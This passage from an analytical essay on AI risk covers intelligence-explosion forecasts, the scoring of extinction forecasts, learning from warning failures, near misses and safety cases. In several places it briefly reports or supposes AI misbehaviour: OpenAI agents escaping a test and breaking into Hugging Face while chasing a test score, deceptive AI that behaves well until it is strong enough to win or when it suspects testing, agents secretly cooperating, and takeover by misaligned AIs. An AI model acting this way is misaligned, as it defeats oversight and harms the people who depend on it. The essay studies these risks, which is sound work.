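In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop accelerates only if the combined effect of these steps is strong enough.

He thinks METR's report shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI recently brought a big increase in useful labour.

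A shortage of computing power could limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. A laboratory with ten thousand brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Some economists thought this limit would take effect almost immediately, but Davidson says a twofold speedup rules that out. He always found it more plausible that the limit would take effect later, and it still might. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, however clever the researchers are with small ones.

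"Research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, is the main hope for getting round the limit. An AI that chose experiments twice as well could learn twice as much from the same chips. Lifland and colleagues treat taste as central to their forecast, and in a typical run of their model that fits METR's figure, AI has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Nobody has shown how far AI's taste can rise above the best human's, or how quickly. Taste is also hard to teach with automatic grading, because it may take months to find out whether a project was a good choice.

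The last step, from effort to better AI, depends on how fast discoveries get harder. Davidson argues that even if AI didn't cause the acceleration, the loop would be stronger than people thought, because if progress sped up without much extra effort, then effort must produce more progress than they assumed. This argument is weaker against nostalgebraist, because a new training method could make progress easy for a while before its gains run out.

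Davidson says an explosion "could go either way". He also says that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it didn't keep accelerating, and that people can't handle that pace. If he means compared with the historical pace, the invented gap would leave time for two complete cycles at double speed and one at triple speed. So people could be short of time for learning even if Naam is right about the loop.

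### From superhuman researchers to superhuman everything

Even if AI fully automated AI research, the resulting systems might not outperform people in other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines usually expect the difficulty to come later, for instance in collecting data from other fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models are less useful at work because they learn poorly.

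In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil said they mainly disagreed about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better uses for a fixed stock of chips and data until it has made many years of progress in months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in that. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

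Kokotajlo expects that AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person does, will disappear once progress speeds up. This is possible, but those weaknesses might stop the speedup before it can remove them. When Patel described him as thinking that everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years, Kokotajlo corrected him. He thinks people will probably have lost control to misaligned AIs by then, unless companies slow down a lot.

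The two men agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that holds for planning how to learn from failures. A company that accepted Erdil's 20% would still be taking a one-in-five chance that its safety process was too slow. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. He had already suggested, in his introduction to Naam's essay, that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without one. But for learning from failures, it matters a lot whether AI takes one year or fourteen to reach that level.

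### What 2027 could show

The simplest test is whether progress keeps accelerating. If Anthropic got a one-off boost, its scores should keep rising at about twice the old pace. If AI is contributing enough to its own improvement, the pace should keep increasing, perhaps to three or four times the old one by the end of the year.

Another useful sign will be how much AI helps researchers, which by Cotra's reasoning has to grow just to keep progress at a steady pace. If Anthropic's staff went from reporting a twelvefold gain to a thirtyfold one while progress stayed at double speed, that would be good evidence for Naam's view that returns diminish quickly. If progress sped up along with the reported gain, that would count against his view. Staff reports may be too optimistic, so an outside measurement would be much better evidence.

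Comparing companies could help separate the effect of labour from the effect of chips. If two companies had similar AI systems and improved at about the same rate, but one had far more computing power for experiments, chips could hardly be the main limit on progress. An investigation like METR's, carried out at OpenAI or Google, would also show whether progress is accelerating across companies or Anthropic is catching up.

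Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who expects superintelligence that year should expect those things too, so seeing them happen wouldn't favour Erdil's view or Kokotajlo's. If companies still depended on their human researchers at the end of 2027, that would count against Kokotajlo's forecast, though not decisively, since he had allowed for 2028 or 2029.

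Outsiders may not get the evidence in time to use it. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and METR could include them because Anthropic gave it access.

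## Forecasts of extinction and whether anyone could score them

By the end of 2027, people should have a fair idea whether Kokotajlo or Erdil made the better forecast about AI research. But nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction or pay out on a bet. If people are still around after the forecast's deadline, anyone who was certain they wouldn't be was wrong.

Forecasters usually get a score for each prediction. For the Brier score, a common method, you take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it, so low scores are good. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 10% chance and reports a probability of *p*. Her expected score is

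0.9 × *p*² + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)²

This is lowest when *p* is 10%, so she does best by being honest. But nobody works out scores after an extinction, so the second half never counts. The remaining part, 0.9 × *p*², is lowest when *p* is zero, so if she cares only about her score, she should say that extinction is impossible.

Survival would also be weak evidence about which of two moderate forecasts was better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If people are still alive in 2100, your confidence in the first person should fall only from 50% to about 48%. These forecasts can be checked against only one outcome, whereas weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rains on a tenth of the days when they give a 10% chance.

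Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes fun of people who answer such a complicated question with a made-up number. His example is Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. But people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much to worry, as Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, points out in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says policy debates already assume that these risks are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the probability they are assuming.

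### The 2022 tournament

Karger helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so its figures are dated. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams, and could win money for persuasive explanations.

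The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar reported. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

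| Group and deadline | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the two groups' forecasts imply similar chances that an AI catastrophe this century would leave at least 5,000 people alive, about 82% for the superforecasters and 75% for the experts. These percentages are rough because they rely on dividing one of a group's medians by another, which doesn't give any individual's answer.

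Like the RAND team, many participants thought the last few people would be very hard to kill. One team pointed out that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, twice the threshold, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

The experts' 25% matches Greenblatt's guess about how often a takeover would kill everyone, but the two figures measure different things. The tournament's teams also considered nuclear wars and drone attacks, which don't require an AI to take over. A takeover that killed nobody would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction, even if it left people permanently powerless. The tournament therefore gives some evidence that some people would survive an AI catastrophe, but no evidence about whether they could act on what they learned.

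The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from any cause as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. People often quote these figures, sometimes as if they were about AI.

There are reasons to be careful with all these numbers. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out. The wording of the question can also change the answers a lot. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% if they asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million if they asked for odds and gave different examples. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody knows how much less.

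### Surveys since then

Larger surveys have similar problems. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. When they asked other researchers about the chance of the same outcome resulting from people failing to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers can't be used to estimate how many people would survive.

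The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 5% by 2050, but the two panels were made up differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could support that policy while thinking extinction has only a 1% chance.

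AI systems now make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several leading models research the risk of catastrophe and update their probabilities every week. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that people need to find out how quickly this success fades on stranger ones. They can't find this out for extinction, because nobody can score a model's forecasts of it, just as nobody can score Hubinger's.

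### Who has been right so far

Forecasts about AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of them with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have done well to expect whatever the company heads promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

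AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

Results from the tournament's short-term questions point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and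 experts 24.6%.

People can forecast better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

Superforecasters probably also underestimated the chance of extinction somewhat, but correcting their view of AI progress wouldn't bring them close to the pessimists. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Given the assumption, they put extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap remained even when both groups assumed extremely capable AI.

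Todd's results also partly support the sceptics. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. Although they were wrong about what AI could do, they have so far been right about how much it would change the world. Extinction would be a change to the world, so their record on AI's effects is at least as relevant as their record on its capabilities. But the record on effects is short, and it would look just as good if an AI were waiting for the right moment to act.

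### Scoring people on nearer questions

One remedy is to find out who forecasts well on questions that do get answered, and trust those people more about extinction. This is difficult because existential risk has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) noted before the tournament began. A proxy here is a nearer event that can be used to judge who is likely to be right about the distant one.

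The first results are discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. The best short-term forecasters did not lean toward optimism or pessimism as a group. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, because the experts did better on AI but not on subjects such as green hydrogen, where they were too hopeful. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change. More questions will have answers in 2030, which may help.

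A better proxy would be an event that the two sides disagree about and that would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They asked experts to draw up networks of possible events and estimate how much each would change the probability of disaster.

Another study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together people who disagreed as strongly as possible. In 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez that the answer to the best question they found about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

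One of their questions shows why. It asked whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance, so the change they expected was about a hundredth of a percentage point. People don't expect to see the evidence that would change their estimates substantially. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in 2026 went some way towards such evidence, though escaping a test is much easier than evading everyone who wants to switch them off. Even if sceptics accepted the result as a clear yes, their estimate would rise only to 1%, far below 25%.

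Both groups put the probability of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. They also gave fairly similar chances of a set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong. That sounds easier to test, but a sceptic who expects trouble in the year 2400 will not live to see whether the forecast was right.

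### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The tournament's organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which doesn't need the event to happen. For questions with deadlines after 2030, each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers could check those predictions straight away and reward the most accurate. The hope is that someone who understands how careful people reach their conclusions will also tend to forecast events accurately.

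Participants who were good at this thought extinction less likely. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, but that group had only five people.

If reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy, this is evidence for the lower figures. There is some evidence that they do on short-term questions, but none yet on long-term ones. The method also rewards people for knowing what others think, and others may be wrong. Someone who knew in 2022 exactly when AI would win a gold medal in mathematics would not have scored any better for knowing it. To score well, they would have had to predict that hardly anyone else knew.

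The superforecasters did better than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The institute notes that superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply have known each other's views.

The results do show one kind of error, though. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, and made much more extreme forecasts for the distant future than for the next few years. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought as the risk of embarrassment fell. That would explain why four months of argument changed so few minds, and it could apply to sceptics too.

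### Bets paid in advance

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, since the pessimist couldn't collect winnings afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and paid him $100 immediately. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

Yudkowsky gets the money up front, so he can spend it even if the world later ends. Ignoring interest, he expects to come out ahead if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the world will end by the deadline. But interest matters over 13 years. If he could have invested the $100 at 2% above inflation, it would have grown to about $129 by 2030, and he would break even at a 35% chance.

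You can also describe the bet as a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, the rate that doubles $100 in 13 years. Somebody with credit card debt might gladly borrow on those terms without expecting the world to end, and a pessimist with plenty of savings might not bother. So the bet shows that Yudkowsky was willing to back his fears with a little money, but it doesn't show how likely he thought the end of the world was.

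Bets like this work even less well for the lower estimates. A 1% chance that the world ends within 13 years should change the interest rate a lender demands by only about 0.08 percentage points. Ordinary doubts about repayment would have a much larger effect, and they would be especially reasonable here, since a borrower who expects to be dead by 2030 has little reason to save money to repay the loan.

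### What survivors can't see in their past

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that history is a misleading guide to the chance of extinction. Survivors can never find in their own past an event that killed everyone, and they will rarely find one that very nearly did. So the record makes the deadliest kinds of event look rarer than they are.

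Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact that kills everyone nine times out of ten. Asteroids miss 500 of the planets. Of the 500 they hit, 50 have survivors. That leaves 550 planets with somebody to study geology, and only 50 of those, or about 9%, have a crater. Anyone who took 9% as the chance of an impact would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the impacts, the bigger the mistake. (Craters on an uninhabited moon would be a better guide.)

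Now suppose you live on one of these planets, don't know the true chance of an impact, and find no crater. You start out thinking the chance was equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Of the planets with survivors, 91% have no crater if the chance was 50%, and 99% have none if it was 10%. Survivors should therefore expect no crater either way. If you take your own survival for granted, finding none lowers your confidence in the higher chance only from 50% to 48%.

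The philosopher Teruji Thomas objects in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survival is evidence too, so you shouldn't take it for granted. A planet has a 55% chance of having survivors under the dangerous theory and 91% under the safe one, so being alive should lower your confidence in the dangerous theory to 38% before you look for craters. Finding none lowers it to 36%. You would also get 36% by ignoring the anthropic shadow and comparing the chances of no impact under the two theories.

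Thomas seems right if yours is the only planet. If there are a great many planets, somebody was bound to survive under either theory, and philosophers disagree about whether your own survival is evidence for one theory over the other.

None of this makes much difference for AI, which has no long record for the anthropic shadow to distort. Suppose one theory gave a 5% chance that AI would have killed everyone by now, another gave no chance, and you thought them equally likely. If you count your survival as evidence, your confidence in the first theory falls from 50% to 48.7%. If you don't, it stays at 50%, a difference of about one percentage point. The record of incidents in 2026 isn't missing deadlier versions either, because none of the agents involved could have killed everyone.

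## How much retrospection is worth as a safeguard

Retrospection would protect nobody after an irreversible catastrophe, but it could prevent one if a warning failure came first.

### What learning from a warning could prevent

Suppose *R* is the risk of irreversible loss if nobody learns from any warning. Learning reduces it to

*R* × (1 − *w* × *t* × *a*)

The three factors describe futures that would otherwise end in irreversible loss:

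- *w* is the chance that a warning failure comes first.
- *t* is the chance that its lesson carries over, so that acting on it would prevent the loss.
- *a* is the chance that people act on the lesson in time.

In the invented forecast with a 40% chance of fast takeoff, the risk of permanently losing control was 35%. If *w* is 0.6, *t* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.4 (also invented), learning prevents 12% of the losses and the risk falls to about 31%. If *a* is only 0.1, the risk falls to about 34%. Even if every lesson carried over and people always acted on it, the risk would still be 14%, because no warning comes in four cases out of ten.

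Cutting the risk of a permanent disaster by four percentage points would be a huge achievement, but a safety plan that relied on that alone would leave nearly nine-tenths of the risk in place.

The factors also tend to be high or low together. A fast takeoff leaves less time for a warning to appear, makes the next system less like the one that failed, and gives people fewer months to respond. The table splits the same 35% by takeoff speed, with made-up factors for each part.

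| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without learning | 15% | 20% |
| *w*, *t* and *a* | 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Share of losses prevented | 44% | 1% |
| Risk with learning | 8.4% | 19.8% |

The total risk falls to about 28%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from slow takeoffs. Fast takeoffs now make up 70% of the remaining risk. Becoming excellent at learning from AI failures would therefore do little to protect a society from a fast takeoff.

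Confidence in learning from failures could even do harm. If companies build faster because they expect to fix their mistakes, and this raises the underlying risk from 35% to 40%, the 12% reduction from learning would lower it only to 35.2%. That is slightly worse than the original risk, and people would also have gone through the warning failures.

### Why the mode doesn't matter here

None of this depends on which outcome is most likely. In the invented forecast, the way we group outcomes changes which bad outcome is most likely, but learning reduces the risk by four points whichever grouping we use.

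Even if the most likely AI catastrophe is recoverable, it may be wrong to relax, because less likely ones could still account for most of the harm. Retrospection may also be useful if extinction is the most likely catastrophe, since a warning could come first. In either case, it is useful to ask how often a future heading for permanent loss would first give people a usable warning.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a related rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The 31% risk left after learning is about three million times that limit. Even the 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that superforecasters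 gave in the 2022 tournament is 38,000 times the limit.

The comparison is loose, since a flight is one of millions and people may build the first dangerously powerful AI only once. Price's rule also covers only when to take a risk seriously, not how much to give up to avoid it, which Schell's arithmetic was meant to settle.

### A climb to Armageddon

Safety measures can prevent the small failures that would have served as warnings. In the philosophy paper *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that some safety work therefore makes people less safe. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her get higher. With the chalk she would fall from a greater height, and might die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her.

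The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. The paper suggests counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

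The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels. But an AI that seems safe attracts users and money, and its makers go on to build a stronger one. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers answer that every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes very fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger grew at the same average pace, they argue, a single period when danger was ahead would be enough for disaster. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where disaster follows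 the first time Luthor is ahead and is worse the later that happens.

These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain. If the climber has a fair chance of reaching the top, the case against chalk depends on how good that chance is.

Other critics accept that failure will come but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would work against a very powerful AI, because damage is harder to undo than to cause. They do concede that some measures both prevent failure and soften it, just as handles fixed to a cliff help a climber get higher and give her something to grab if she falls.

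The most important reply for retrospection is that people learn from falling. A broken ankle forces a climber to rethink how she climbs, while a slight bruise may not. On this view, chalk could be worth giving because it makes the first fall worse. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk makes one climb go worse, it makes every climb go worse, so looking at many climbs strengthens their case.

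That response treats the climbs as separate, but learning connects them. If breaking an ankle leads her to give up climbing, there are no later falls to count. The philosophers mention this possibility in a footnote, calling it somewhat naive but admitting they have no knock-down argument against it.

The argument's biggest weakness is that it judges a safety measure by how bad the first failure is. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but it cuts the total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that nobody can be so sure of what AI will do, and that the loss of the village might have led the town to protect itself.

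The formula gives a rough estimate of how much that last possibility matters. Suppose a safety measure stops so many small accidents that *w* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while *t* and *a* stay at 0.5 and 0.4. Learning then prevents 6% of losses instead of 12%. The measure still leaves people better off if it directly lowers the underlying risk from 35% to below about 32.8%, even without counting the people the small accidents would have killed. So losing the warnings does harm, but a measure that does a moderate amount of good can easily outweigh it.

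Some safety measures also produce warnings. A monitor that reads an agent's activity can reveal an attempted break-in before anybody gets hurt, so it raises *w*. The argument has more force against measures that make a model behave well enough to sell without showing whether its aims are any better. One reader on LessWrong, an online forum, said their own proposed alignment methods were open to this criticism. Another objected that the example of the climber fits very poorly because the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause or a halt, which would mean asking her to come down.

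### Accidents as a route to survival

Cappelen and Hawthorne take a more hopeful view of accidents in a paper with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
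- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

People need only one of these four to work, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI rules but leaves people free in their personal lives.

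Accidents matter mainly because they affect the chance of a ban. Governments and companies now have strong reasons to keep developing AI, there is little agreement that the danger is real, and rivals would carry on if any of them stopped. An accident could change people's minds about the danger and give every country the same obvious thing to ban, such as the AI ability that caused it.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Larger accidents make a stronger case for a ban but are less likely, and the largest leave too few people to benefit from one. The third condition may be the hardest to meet, because companies can usually point to something they have since fixed, as OpenAI could after its agents' break-ins in 2026.

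The paper's historical examples are mixed on whether disasters restrain a technology. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and no government has banned cars. No accident has held back a technology for a thousand years, the sort of period discussed in the paper.

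A hypothetical case called the Crucial Scenario illustrates a downside of preventing accidents. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts AI research. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have stopped AI research in time.

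The paper recommends putting some safety work into "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near-accident into a ban. It doesn't recommend letting a disaster happen. In one of its examples, the four routes to survival have chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the risk of destruction is about 48%. If preparation raised the chance of a ban from 30% to 40%, the risk would fall to about 41%. A reduction of seven percentage points would be a very large benefit from some draft treaties and a few years of diplomacy, though nobody knows whether such preparation would achieve that much.

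Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, worry about where this reasoning leads. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also think the right accident may never happen, because a deceptive AI could behave well until it was strong enough to win. In that case *w* is close to zero and all the preparation is wasted. They suggest using anger about lost jobs instead, and even consider speeding up automation so that workers feel the shock all at once.

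In replies to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that accident leveraging doesn't mean causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They are also unsure about the alternative, because the Luddites failed to stop the machines, anger in one country has little effect on policy in another, and AI becomes harder to remove as more businesses use it. One of their few encouraging examples is New Jersey, where a law partly inspired by fears of automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol.

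*AI Survival Stories* accepts that policies can make accidents more likely as a side effect, and says that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards over requiring them to get a licence first. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, imagines a regulator who interprets the safety rules loosely because an accident would rally support for a ban. That regulator would be using the victims as a mere means of protecting other people. Sterri and Skjelbred also raise a practical objection, that few people will trust what you say should be learned from an accident if you did nothing to prevent it.

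So the defensible version is to try hard to prevent every accident and also plan for the ones that happen anyway. This doesn't reduce safety, and it raises *a*, the lowest of the three factors in the invented example.

### Learning from near misses

People can also learn from accidents that nearly happened. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, studied how organisations learn from events too rare to provide much experience. Some examine the few events they have in much more detail, and others simulate events that never took place.

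Near-miss analysis does some of both. Investigators ask what stopped the event from becoming a disaster and how likely that was to work. If two aircraft avoid a collision only because a pilot happens to look up, and a pilot would look up nine times out of ten, the event counts as a tenth of a collision. A hundred such events a year would suggest about ten collisions a year, even if there had been none so far.

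*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports that managers tend to count near misses as successes, so they feel safer after an event that ought to worry them. A run of luck makes this worse. If each escape has a 10% chance of ending badly, there is still a 59% chance that none of the first five will, and by then the company may have a reputation for handling escapes. People take more care if they think of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

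In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to score well on a test, which limited the harm they did. Analysts studying it as a near miss would ask what the same agents would have done with the same access and a more harmful goal. That question is worth asking, but nobody can answer it with a number. Aviation analysts can estimate how often a pilot looks up in time because they have decades of flights to draw on. AI analysts have only a few months of incidents, involving models that companies have already replaced.

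The reported incidents may also be unusual. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, Van der Schaaf and Kanse ask whether reporting schemes capture a representative sample of what happens. For AI incidents they probably don't, because a clumsy agent is easier to catch than a careful one. Lessons from clumsy agents might apply poorly to the systems that matter most.

Someone then has to use the lesson. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents*, 2015 guidelines from the European safety association ESReDA, lists five steps that must all be completed for learning to be effective: reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out, and checking that it worked. If each step has an 80% chance of success, all five succeed only 33% of the time. A value of 0.4 for *a* may therefore be generous even for a company that does each step fairly well.

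March and colleagues say that all such methods offer possible insights but don't guarantee valid knowledge, better performance or even an organisation's survival.

### Imagining the post-mortem

If people can't investigate the catastrophe, they can imagine that it has already happened and ask why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a version of this called a premortem. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to assume that it has failed badly. Everyone writes down possible reasons on their own, the group reads them all out, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. People can voice doubts more easily this way because the leader has asked them to explain a failure rather than to support the plan.

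Barak's essay about what went wrong by 2030 is a premortem for the whole of AI, and *AI 2027* works in much the same way. Unlike near-miss analysis, both can draw attention to dangers that have no precedent.

A premortem can only find failures that someone thinks of. The designers of Castle Bravo thought lithium-7 was inert, so a premortem would probably not have identified it as the cause of an oversized blast. It might still have helped to ask which of their assumptions, if wrong, could make the blast much bigger than planned, and which of those they had tested. A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is, and a team that has prepared for one disaster may feel ready for all of them.

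An imagined failure is most useful if it leads to a check that somebody can carry out now. A story in which AI agents secretly cooperate should end by naming the log that would show the cooperation, the person who reads that log, and the person who can stop the run. A premortem that asked who would need to be told might have helped OpenAI in May 2026, when one team noticed warning signs that didn't reach the leaders who needed them.

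### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators in the nuclear and offshore oil industries have long asked for them. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than on critics.

An AI company could argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried, or that the model has no wish to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. Testing the second requires people who can attack the safeguards as cleverly as the model would. The third depends on understanding the model's aims, and good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of them if the model suspects it is being tested. Safety cases are therefore likely to be least convincing for the most dangerous systems.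 A regulator could treat an unconvincing case as useful information and refuse permission.

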